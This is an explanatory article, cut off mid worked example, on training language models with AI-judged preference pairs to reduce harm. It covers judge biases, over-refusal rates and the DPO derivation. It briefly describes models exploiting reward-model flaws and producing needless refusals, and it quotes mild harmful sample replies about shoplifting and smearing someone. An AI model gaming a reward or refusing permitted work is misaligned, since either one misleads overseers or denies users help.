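# Training language models on AI-judged response pairs to reduce harmful output, and what it does to fluency

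## What is contrastive preference training, and what does AI feedback replace?

Contrastive preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labeled as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Developers use this method to make models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. The labels originally came from people, but since 2022 many have come from other language models, a practice researchers call AI feedback.

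### Probabilities and imitation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

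Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the model. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. Real responses are often hundreds of tokens long, so their probabilities are tiny, and researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A harmful response is a string of tokens with some probability, like any other response. Making the model less harmful means moving probability away from such strings, since the model contains no list of permitted and forbidden answers.

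The first set of probabilities comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, some of it vile. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. Learning to imitate good answers does much to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions.

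Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model no examples of what to avoid. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so making a good answer more likely must make some other responses less likely, but the training objective doesn't specify which. Other good answers may become less likely, and a bad answer that shares most of its wording with the good one may become more likely. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that supervised learning can teach safety if the data represent it well enough, but that its token-by-token objective is "only an indirect proxy" for the qualities of a whole response.

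Imitation can also stop improving a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model family, reports that further fine-tuning on reasoning traces from another model, Qwen3 32B, made the family's reasoning model worse. Training on pairs that contrasted such traces with poorer ones from a much smaller model improved it. This result concerns reasoning rather than harm, but it shows that a pair can carry information that the better response alone does not.

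### The preference pair

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Many papers call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected". *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) contains a prompt and two responses that could form a mild example. A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. One response cheerfully recommends a made-up app, and the other explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might land the user in legal trouble. Labelling the second response as preferred would complete the pair.

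The label records only which of the two responses is preferred. It doesn't record how much better that response is or whether it is any good, so two rude replies make a valid pair if one is less rude. Ranking two texts is much easier for the labeller than writing an ideal one, but the label doesn't identify which of the many differences between the texts mattered.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

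The established way to learn from such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, then optimising the language model against the reward model.

SFT handles the first step. For the second, Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful response. Workers on the "red-teaming" task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other one became the preferred response for training. The base dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness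 and 42,000 for harm.

The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Fitting adjusts it until the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point gap means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a two-point gap means 88%. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read, and the last step needs many such scores.

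In that step the language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a constraint, this tends to go wrong because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people and gives high scores to some texts that nobody would want to read. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities depart from those of a frozen copy, the reference model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the departure, and a number called beta sets its strength. According to Srivastava and Aggarwal, the penalty keeps the model from degenerating into "incoherent gibberish" that exploits flaws in the reward. The standard method thus already included a safeguard for fluency,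 though it is no longer universal. The *Olmo 3* developers dropped the penalty from their later reinforcement learning stage, which relies heavily on answers that a program can check, and reported no instability.

### The cost of human labels, and what replaced them

Human comparisons cost more than AI ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human preference label and $0.06 for one from a model. The gap has since widened. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook gives a dollar or more for a human label and less than a cent for an AI one.

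Using people to judge harm has another drawback, because they have to read the harmful text. DeepMind researchers acknowledged in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that asking people to annotate toxicity "necessarily exposes them to toxic language", and they gave their annotators wellbeing training, other tasks to alternate with and the right to opt out. Conditions were worse in Kenya, where TIME reported that workers employed through the outsourcing company Sama spent months classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI. They earned less than $2 an hour, and TIME reported that the work affected them badly. They were classifying texts rather than comparing pairs, but the exposure is much the same.

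How much a well-run labelling job harms raters is harder to establish. DeepMind ran two small pilots for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), with 120 raters in total. Only 14 thought they had encountered harmful language, and none of them rated the task as worse for their well-being than similar tasks without it. This is weak reassurance because so few people were exposed. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) still recommends capping annotators' daily exposure and spreading the difficult material across a team.

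The labels are also noisy. In their study of human feedback, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*Constitutional AI* kept the RLHF pipeline but used a language model instead of crowdworkers to label harmlessness. Bai and colleagues gave the model each pair of responses with a written principle, and it chose the less harmful response. This produced 182,831 comparisons. At the 2023 rates, labelling them would have cost about $122,000 with people and about $11,000 with a model, though these estimates are rough because the rates come from labelling summaries.

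In this founding case, AI feedback replaced the people who compare potentially harmful responses. People still supplied the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, wrote the 16 principles, and wrote some 42,000 of the prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A single reward model then learned from the human helpfulness labels and the AI harmlessness labels. Developers who wanted a different standard of harmlessness could rewrite a principle and relabel the responses without collecting new human judgements.

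### Judge, pairs and algorithm

This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a name that causes some confusion. Training on preferences requires three separate decisions that the literature often conflates: who judges the responses, what the pairs contain, and which training algorithm to use.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the source of the feedback, human or AI, as the key distinction between RLHF and RLAIF. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes the same point in terms of probability. In RLAIF, the probability that an AI prefers one response to another is used in place of the probability that a human does. The important questions are then how closely the two probabilities match and how the AI judge's biases affect the model trained on its feedback.

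Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, using a loss much like a classifier's, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The contrast between the two responses changes their probabilities directly, rather than through a reward model as in RLHF. DPO works the same way whoever supplied the labels. *TaP* (2025), which presents a system for generating preference data automatically, used one dataset from that system to train reward models and to train language models with both PPO and DPO.

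A developer can use an AI judge and DPO together, so it makes little sense to ask whether RLAIF is better than DPO. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a study of making generated text sound more like speech, uses the name RLAIF for this combination, in which the judge's labels go directly into DPO with no reward model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) pairs an AI judge with reinforcement learning instead. The judge compares complete runs by a tool-using agent, two at a time, and picks the safer one or declares a tie. Four runs per task require six comparisons, and each run earns one point per win and half a point per tie, for a total reward between zero and three.

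The contents of the pairs can matter just as much. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of building safety pairs for DPO. The preferred response was either a refusal written by a person or one the model itself generated under a suitable system prompt. Training on the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget things it had learned earlier, while training on the self-generated ones had neither effect.

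### Harm, fluency, relevance and helpfulness

"Harmful output" covers both toxic text, such as insults, slurs and threats, and compliance with dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues invited red-teamers to provoke the model into either kind, by getting it to use toxic language or to help with a harmful goal such as planning a bank robbery. A model can improve on one and not the other. It might stop producing insults, for example, but still give polite instructions for making a poison. Anyone claiming that training reduced harm therefore has to specify which kind.

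Training a model to reduce harmful output might damage two other qualities, fluency and relevance. Fluency is how well formed and natural the text is, whatever its content. Relevance is whether the response addresses what the prompt asked. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. "Cotton grows best in warm places with plenty of sunshine" is fluent but irrelevant. "Shirt in the cold water rinse, after salt on stain putting" is relevant but disfluent, and the user would much prefer it.

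Helpfulness is broader than fluency or harmlessness because it depends on whether the response does the user any good, which also takes correctness and enough detail. A needless refusal can score very differently on these measures. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is fluent and harmless, but it doesn't help the user remove the wine.

An AI judge may be told to rate fluency for one task but not for another. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes two uses of the same judge. To filter their SFT data, the developers had it rate accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality separately, and kept only responses with full marks on all five. To build most of their preference pairs, they had it give a single helpfulness score based on usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity, but not fluency.

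### Present use

DPO is the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), and several open recipes from 2025 and 2026 combine it with an AI judge. LLM-jp-4, from October 2026, goes through SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* says its developers sampled four answers to each prompt, scored them with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and paired the best with the worst, producing about 150,000 pairs. For Olmo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from a pool of 23 models' answers. Another 125,000 pairs had no judge; the preferred response came from a strong model and the other from a weak one. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was trained on judge-free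 pairs of this kind, reused from Olmo 3's reasoning model. The Swiss developers of *Apertus* (2025) also used an AI judge, but had it score answers against a written charter of values and trained on the scores instead of on pairs. In the recipes with public counts, safety is a small part of the preference data, at under 1% of LLM-jp-4's pairs and about 6% of the prompts in the judge-free set for *Olmo 3*'s reasoning model. Most of this training is therefore meant to improve helpfulness or reasoning, and a finished model's good score is weak evidence of what the harm-focused pairs did to it.

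## How does a model make the pairs and judge them?

A preference pair can be labeled by a judge that compares the two responses or by a classifier that scores each one separately. Alternatively, the developer can ask a model for one good answer and one bad answer, so no judging is needed.

### Two samples and a judge

*Constitutional AI* established the usual way to use an AI judge. Bai and colleagues took a model they had already fine-tuned on less harmful answers and sampled two responses from it for each prompt. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A second model, usually one that had only been pretrained, judged each pair.

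The judging model only continues text, so the question must be written as text that the answer would naturally continue. The template gives the conversation so far and one principle for choosing between the responses. It then lists the responses as options (A) and (B) and ends with "The answer is:". A few completed examples in the same format come before all this, a technique called few-shot prompting that matters a good deal.

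Bai and colleagues drew one of their sixteen principles at random for each comparison. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Another is to choose the less harmful response while avoiding any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Many of the principles overlap, but drawing from all sixteen produced a noticeably more robust reward model than using only one.

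The judge never has to write out its answer. The researchers read off the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{“(A)”})}{P(\text{“(A)”}) + P(\text{“(B)”})}$$

If the judge gives "(A)" a probability of 0.30 and "(B)" a probability of 0.10, with the rest going to other continuations, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. This is a soft label. A hard label would round it to 1 and 0. The reward model learns from the soft label by minimising

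$$-\,p_A \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1 - p_A)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where r is the reward model's score for a response and σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. The loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p_A / (1 − p_A)). A label of 0.75 therefore asks for a gap of 1.1 points, while a hard label asks for a gap as large as possible. Soft labels gave Bai and colleagues much better results. They suspected that this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that it was right about as often as its probabilities implied.

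Having the judge reason step by step before choosing made larger models more accurate, but the written reasoning usually named a winner, which pushed the soft labels close to 0 or 1. A rather crude fix was to clamp every label to between 40% and 60%, which limits the score gap to about 0.4 points. Without the clamp, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses.

### Two opposed prompts

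Two responses sampled from the same prompt are often similar, which makes them harder to judge. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using two versions of the prompt, one encouraging a harmless response and the other a harmful one. It labels the response to the first as preferred and the response to the second as dispreferred, regardless of what they contain.

The two versions differ by a few words in brackets. Each conversation in the training set ends with "Assistant:", after which the model writes its response. Yang and colleagues inserted a cue just before that colon. In their simplest experiment, the cues included "(harmless response)" and "(harmful response)". For the main experiment, they wrote sixteen pairs of cues to correspond to Bai and colleagues' sixteen principles, and drew one pair at random each time. Some pairs name opposite qualities, such as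 "(thoughtful response)" and "(thoughtless response)", and one pair has the model simulate "a very kind person" or "a really evil person". To sharpen the contrast, the researchers also marked the assistant's earlier turns with the opposite cue.

Yang and colleagues set two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible. The second rule is needed because the reward model can learn from any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected responses. If the harmless cue also made responses longer, the reward model would learn to score long responses highly. A similar problem arose when the cues mentioned politeness. The model quickly learned to raise its reward by opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions.

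This method takes less computation than judging, because no model has to read both responses together. Its labels can be wrong, since a small model doesn't always follow the cue. In one printed example, a user wants to vandalise someone's mailbox. The response to the harmless cue begins "There are lots of ways I can help you with that", then declines to be specific. The response to the harmful cue tells the user that asking "shows that you don't even know right from wrong". The label marks the first response as better, but many people would pick the second.

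### An answer and its revision

A developer can also start from a bad answer and have a model improve it. In the stage before their comparisons, Bai and colleagues sampled an answer to a provocative prompt, asked the same model to critique it under one of the principles, and then asked for a rewrite. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the first answer recommended small items such as candy and gum. The critique was that this was advice on committing a crime, and the revision advised against theft and suggested assistance programs and food banks.

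An original response and its revision make a preference pair with no further judging. Bai and colleagues used their revisions only for supervised fine-tuning, but a later method, CLAIR, pairs each revision with its original. Labeling a first revision as the better response should be fairly safe, since Bai and colleagues found that it almost always removed most of the harm. Their critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made little difference.

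Further rounds of revision are riskier. In the grocery example, the model objected in its fourth critique that discussing illegal activity might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the conversation suggested that the user was a child. Its fourth revision still mentioned food banks but no longer mentioned that theft is illegal. Reward models trained on human preferences scored successive revisions as more harmless but less helpful. A developer who paired late revisions with earlier ones would thus teach the model to give up some helpfulness for small gains in harmlessness.

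### A score for each response

The remaining approach is to sample several responses, score each separately, and pair a high scorer with a low one. LLM-jp-4's developers did this with an AI judge's helpfulness scores. For harm, the scorer can be a reward model from earlier preference training or a toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. When there are many responses, scoring each one takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Ten responses need 10 scores, compared with 45 pairwise judgements.

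A tool that scores each response on its own can mishandle refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined how tools for measuring bias treat them. The classifier toxic-bert flagged no refusals. HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words, matched every one, because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. If a developer built pairs with these tools, the same polite refusal could be preferred under one and dispreferred under the other.

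### Two bad replies and one label

Yang and colleagues give an example of a judge comparing two replies that differ little. A user has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation and now wants to make a damaging accusation. They sampled two replies from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and had the same model judge them. The first reply suggests making the accusation in a tweet, and the second suggests a vaguer accusation. Both help the user do something unethical, but the judge scored the first at 0.422 and the second at 0.577.

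If the reward model fitted this label exactly, it would score the second reply about 0.3 points higher. That is a weak preference, but about three-fifths of the judge's labels were weaker still. Much of the reward model's training data, which covered over 40,000 conversations, therefore had labels close to 50-50.

For the same conversation, the opposed prompts produced one reply beginning "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and another beginning "By all means, please do", and it is clear without a judge which is less harmful.

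The larger LLaMA-30B also misjudged a pair of its own replies to this user, even though they clearly differed. One asked "How do you want to do it?" and the other said it would be best not to make the claim if it wasn't true. A harmlessness judge should prefer the second, but the model scored the first higher, at 0.514 to 0.485.

### How well the early judges agreed with people

To compare the labels on a larger scale, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and tested each model on 2,000 pairs that Anthropic's crowdworkers had labelled. The figures below show how often each reward model favoured the same response as the crowdworker on the harmlessness pairs. They measure the judge indirectly, since the reward model adds its own errors.

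| Source of the labels | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge without examples | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| AI judge with few-shot examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |
| Opposed prompts (RLCD) | 52.4% | 55.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so none of these results is impressive. The first is remarkable, though, because reversing all of that reward model's judgments would raise its agreement with people from 35.6% to 64.4%, the best in the table. This means the model had learned something about harm, but its judgments tended to be the reverse of people's. The same judges did much better on helpfulness, where the corresponding reward models agreed with people 60.6% and 66.2% of the time.

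Yang and colleagues suggest several causes, some of which explain a score below chance better than others. Near-identical responses produce noisy labels, but noise only pulls agreement towards 50%, not below it. Position bias, a tendency to pick whichever response comes first or second, should also only add noise if the order of the responses is random. Yang and colleagues suspected the 7B judge of favouring the second option, which won in all five of their printed harmlessness examples but in only two of the five for helpfulness.

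Their other two suggestions could push agreement below 50%. First, some of the sixteen principles call for the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" response, and for a dangerous request the helpful answer may be the harmful one. Second, a small model may respond more to the words in the question than to their meaning, so asking which response is "less harmful" may push it towards the harmful one. Conflicting principles can't be the full explanation, because the 7B judge still performed poorly when Yang and colleagues used principles that mentioned only harm. This makes the second suggestion more plausible, at least for the small model, but nobody tested it directly.

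Larger size and few-shot examples both helped the judge, but it did better than chance only with both. Bai and colleagues had similarly found that judges needed few-shot prompting and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance at judging harm, and their own judge had 52 billion.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the response pairs from their opposed prompts but had the judge relabel them, then trained a second model on the result. GPT-4 compared the two models for harmlessness. At 7B, it chose the model trained on the original labels 86% of the time, so the 7B model was much better at writing contrasting responses than at telling them apart afterwards. At 30B, it chose the original-label model only 54.6% of the time, and the relabelled version was slightly better on helpfulness.

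The human labels may also be flawed. Bai and colleagues believed that crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers when Anthropic collected this data, so a judge that preferred a thoughtful reply would sometimes be marked wrong. A judge's agreement with people also imperfectly predicts how the finished model will behave. The 30B judge without examples scored below chance, but Yang and colleagues thought that the model trained on its labels did a reasonable job of avoiding harm.

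### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Current judges are far better than LLaMA-7B, and on clear-cut harms they can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3 and three people rate the severity of harm in 80 samples on a five-point scale. For the models' reasoning, a judge and a person gave exactly the same score 84.7% of the time, while two people did so 80.9% of the time. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge matched 86.4% of some 7,800 human labels for hate speech. On 900 newer texts it matched 87.6% and mostly erred towards caution, labelling 58 harmless texts as hateful and 19 hateful texts as harmless.

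In those tests, judges assess one text at a time. Preference training requires them to choose the safer of two responses, which seems to be harder. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs that trained annotators had labelled for safety. Agreement with the annotators ranged from 62% to 71%, and every judge fell below 60% on pairs about self-harm. Some of the disagreement arose because the annotators had a detailed rubric and examples that the judges did not. The judges were all models from 2024 or earlier.

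More recent judges still disagree about close cases. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) had GPT-4.1 rank four responses to each prompt and compared its rankings with those of two other judges. The rank correlation was 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Leaving ties aside, two judges put about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order. Agreement rose above 99% where GPT-4.1 had ranked one particular response first and another last. The response ranked first in those cases had a bias that the experiment was designed to study, so judges can agree almost perfectly on a choice that a developer wouldn't want.

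AI judges agree much more about some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges responses to requests concerning violence, self-harm and crime, and to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The judges agreed fairly closely on the first group. On the second, only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

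Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages to test whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Command-A gave the same safety verdict on the advice responses 98.7% of the time, but it rated nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.80 on the violent requests. Even that score may overstate its consistency, because the model that wrote the responses mostly refused those requests, and refusals are easy to recognise.

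A judge that is accurate on one kind of text may not be accurate on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed near chance on text produced under adversarial attack, which can look quite different from the text used to validate them.

### Position, apology and length

A judge may also choose a response for reasons unrelated to safety. To test for this, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added text to a response that didn't affect its safety, then asked the judge to compare the altered version with the original. Because the two versions are equally safe, the judge should call a tie.

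Apologies had the largest effect. The researchers added a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response without changing the rest. In one example, the response apologized and then gave the user the full list of tweets they had requested promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. When judging which version was safer, GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97 points out of a possible 100 for the one with the apology, and GPT-4o had a net preference of 83. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

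A second test was closer to ordinary use. The judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they altered all its responses. Adding apologies now changed the win rate by up to 15 points. The order of the responses had a larger effect, with Claude 3 Haiku favouring the second one by 29 points. Adding a fake citation lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, and nobody has explained why.

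Position bias persists in newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers general tasks rather than safety, found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when asked the same question again, with a reliability of 0.992. It also had one of the worst position biases in the study. A judge that always picks the second response is perfectly repeatable, so getting the same verdict twice is little evidence that the verdict is right.

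The usual precaution is to present each pair in both orders, but this can make judgments worse, at least on general tasks. On comparisons designed to mislead a judge, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping positions made three judges worse by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning was the best single strategy on those comparisons for three of the models.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges prefer longer answers. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword responses at greater length without changing their meaning, win rates on safety changed by less than 2.5 points. In *Judging the Judges*, three models preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Because the preference varies by judge, a developer has to test the one that will do the labelling.

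I would worry more about the apology bias than the position bias, even though the position result is larger. Shuffling the order of responses turns position bias into noise, which weakens the training signal without favoring any kind of response. Shuffling doesn't remove an apology bias, because the apology is part of the response, so the reward model, or the language model under DPO, will learn that apologetic answers are better. The apology result comes from older judges, though, and newer ones may have improved.

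Combining judges reduces bias somewhat. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of three models, two of which favored opposite positions in the pair. This jury was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges and agreed with people about as well as the best single judge. Its verdicts were still affected by apologies in the responses and by the order in which the responses appeared.

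### Refusals and narrower questions

AI judges also tend to rate refusals favourably. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, separated refusals that cite ethics or safety from those that cite a technical limit, such as no access to current data. AI judges rated the ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but there was no such gap for the technical ones. *Refusal Is Not Scored* found that one judge recognised a refusal as a possible harm in only about one case in fifteen.

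Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant proposed asking judges more specific questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of asking which response is safer. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labelling system along these lines. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers ten narrow questions about the prompt and the response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, and harmful compliance. The response with the higher-ranked verdict becomes the preferred one.

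Lyu and Rahmani then asked the same language model to judge the pairs directly, and it reversed the rule-based verdict on 93 of 443. They trained copies of one model, Gemma 4 12B, with DPO on each set of labels and tested them on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The copies trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6% of these prompts, compared with 40.5% for the copies trained on the rule-based labels and 45.2% for the model before training. Only the rule-based labels reduced the model's excessive caution. Both sets of copies refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the pairs came from a set selected with the rule-based system, and it covers only one trained model.

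Their records also show a fault that would not be visible from the verdicts alone. In an earlier version, the language model was shown a response while it answered the questions about the prompt. For 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same prompt differently depending on which response it was shown. For example, it might say that a request asked for instructions when shown one response but not the other. Having the model read each prompt once, without a response, changed the preferred response in 65 of the 465 pairs that remained usable.

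A model can still answer narrow questions incorrectly. On prompts that six people had also annotated, the language model agreed with them 76% of the time about whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. In all 43 of its mistakes, it labeled a prompt as asking for instructions when the people had not. It also failed to give usable answers for eight of the 200 prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. It replied to each with a refusal or a message of support instead of classifying the text as asked.

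## How does the training loss make a harmful response less likely?

Training turns preference labels, however the developer obtained them, into changes in the model's probabilities. It does this using a loss, a number that gets lower as those probabilities better match the labels. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss.

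The RLHF and DPO losses come from the same formula. The derivation needs only exponentials and natural logarithms. We write exp(z) for e to the power z, where e is about 2.718, and log for the natural logarithm, which undoes exp. The log of a ratio is the log of the numerator minus the log of the denominator.

### From scores to preferences

Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them in pairs. Suppose that every response to a prompt has a score r. Write y_w for the preferred (winning) response and y_l for the dispreferred (losing) one. The chance that the first beats the second is

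$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{\exp(r_w)}{\exp(r_w) + \exp(r_l)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_w - r_l))} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(r_w) gives the second. DPO depends on the fact that only the difference between the scores matters. For example, scores of 3 and 1 predict the same preference as scores of 103 and 101.

The formula gives each response a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge that applies a different principle to each comparison, as Bai and colleagues' judge did, could produce such cycles.

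The reward model's loss on a pair is minus the log of the probability it gave to the actual label:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The loss is 0.693 when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.127 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.127 if it scores two points lower. Training can lower the loss by raising the preferred response's score, lowering the other response's score, or both.

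### The best model under a KL penalty

Once RLHF has a reward model, it trains the language model to earn a high average score without moving far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from this objective. For each prompt x, the aim is to maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

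over the responses y that the model π itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty. If the model becomes ten times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the log of the ratio is 2.3, so with a beta of 0.1 that response costs 0.23 points.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The best model's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table below shows this calculation for an invented prompt with only three possible responses.

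| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Best, β = 10 | Best, β = 1 | Best, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | −1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Refusal with a reason | +1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Off-topic remark | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

A large beta keeps the model close to the reference model, and a small one allows the reward to change it more. The harmful response's probability never reaches zero, because multiplying a positive probability by an exponential can't give zero. A response that the reference model could never produce stays impossible, because multiplying zero by an exponential still gives zero.

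The proof is short. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the objective can absorb the reward into the logarithm, and for each response it becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term does not depend on the model. The second, averaged over the model's responses, is beta times the KL divergence between π and π*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

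Nobody can use this solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 responses of just ten tokens. RLHF avoids this sum by sampling responses and gradually improving the model with reinforcement learning.

### Turning the solution around

Rafailov and colleagues solved the same equation for the reward instead. Taking logs and rearranging gives

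$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, and Z(x) cancels. What remains for each response is beta times a change in log-probability. With the model in training, π, in place of π*, the change for the preferred response is

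$$\Delta_w = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

and Δ_l is the same quantity for the dispreferred one. Putting both into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma( \beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l )$$

Training averages this loss over all the pairs. Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, equal to beta times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The difference between the two rewards is the margin. Every quantity in the loss is straightforward to calculate because a language model can compute the probability of any text.

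Rafailov and colleagues also proved that an implicit reward of this form can express any set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula can, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same best model in the ideal case.

### A worked example

When a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the preferred response explains why that would be wrong, and the dispreferred one recommends an app. Suppose both responses are 200 tokens long, the reference model gives the preferred one a log-probability of −130 and the dispreferred one −100, and beta is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

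The model starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero. The loss therefore starts at −log 0.5, or 0.693.

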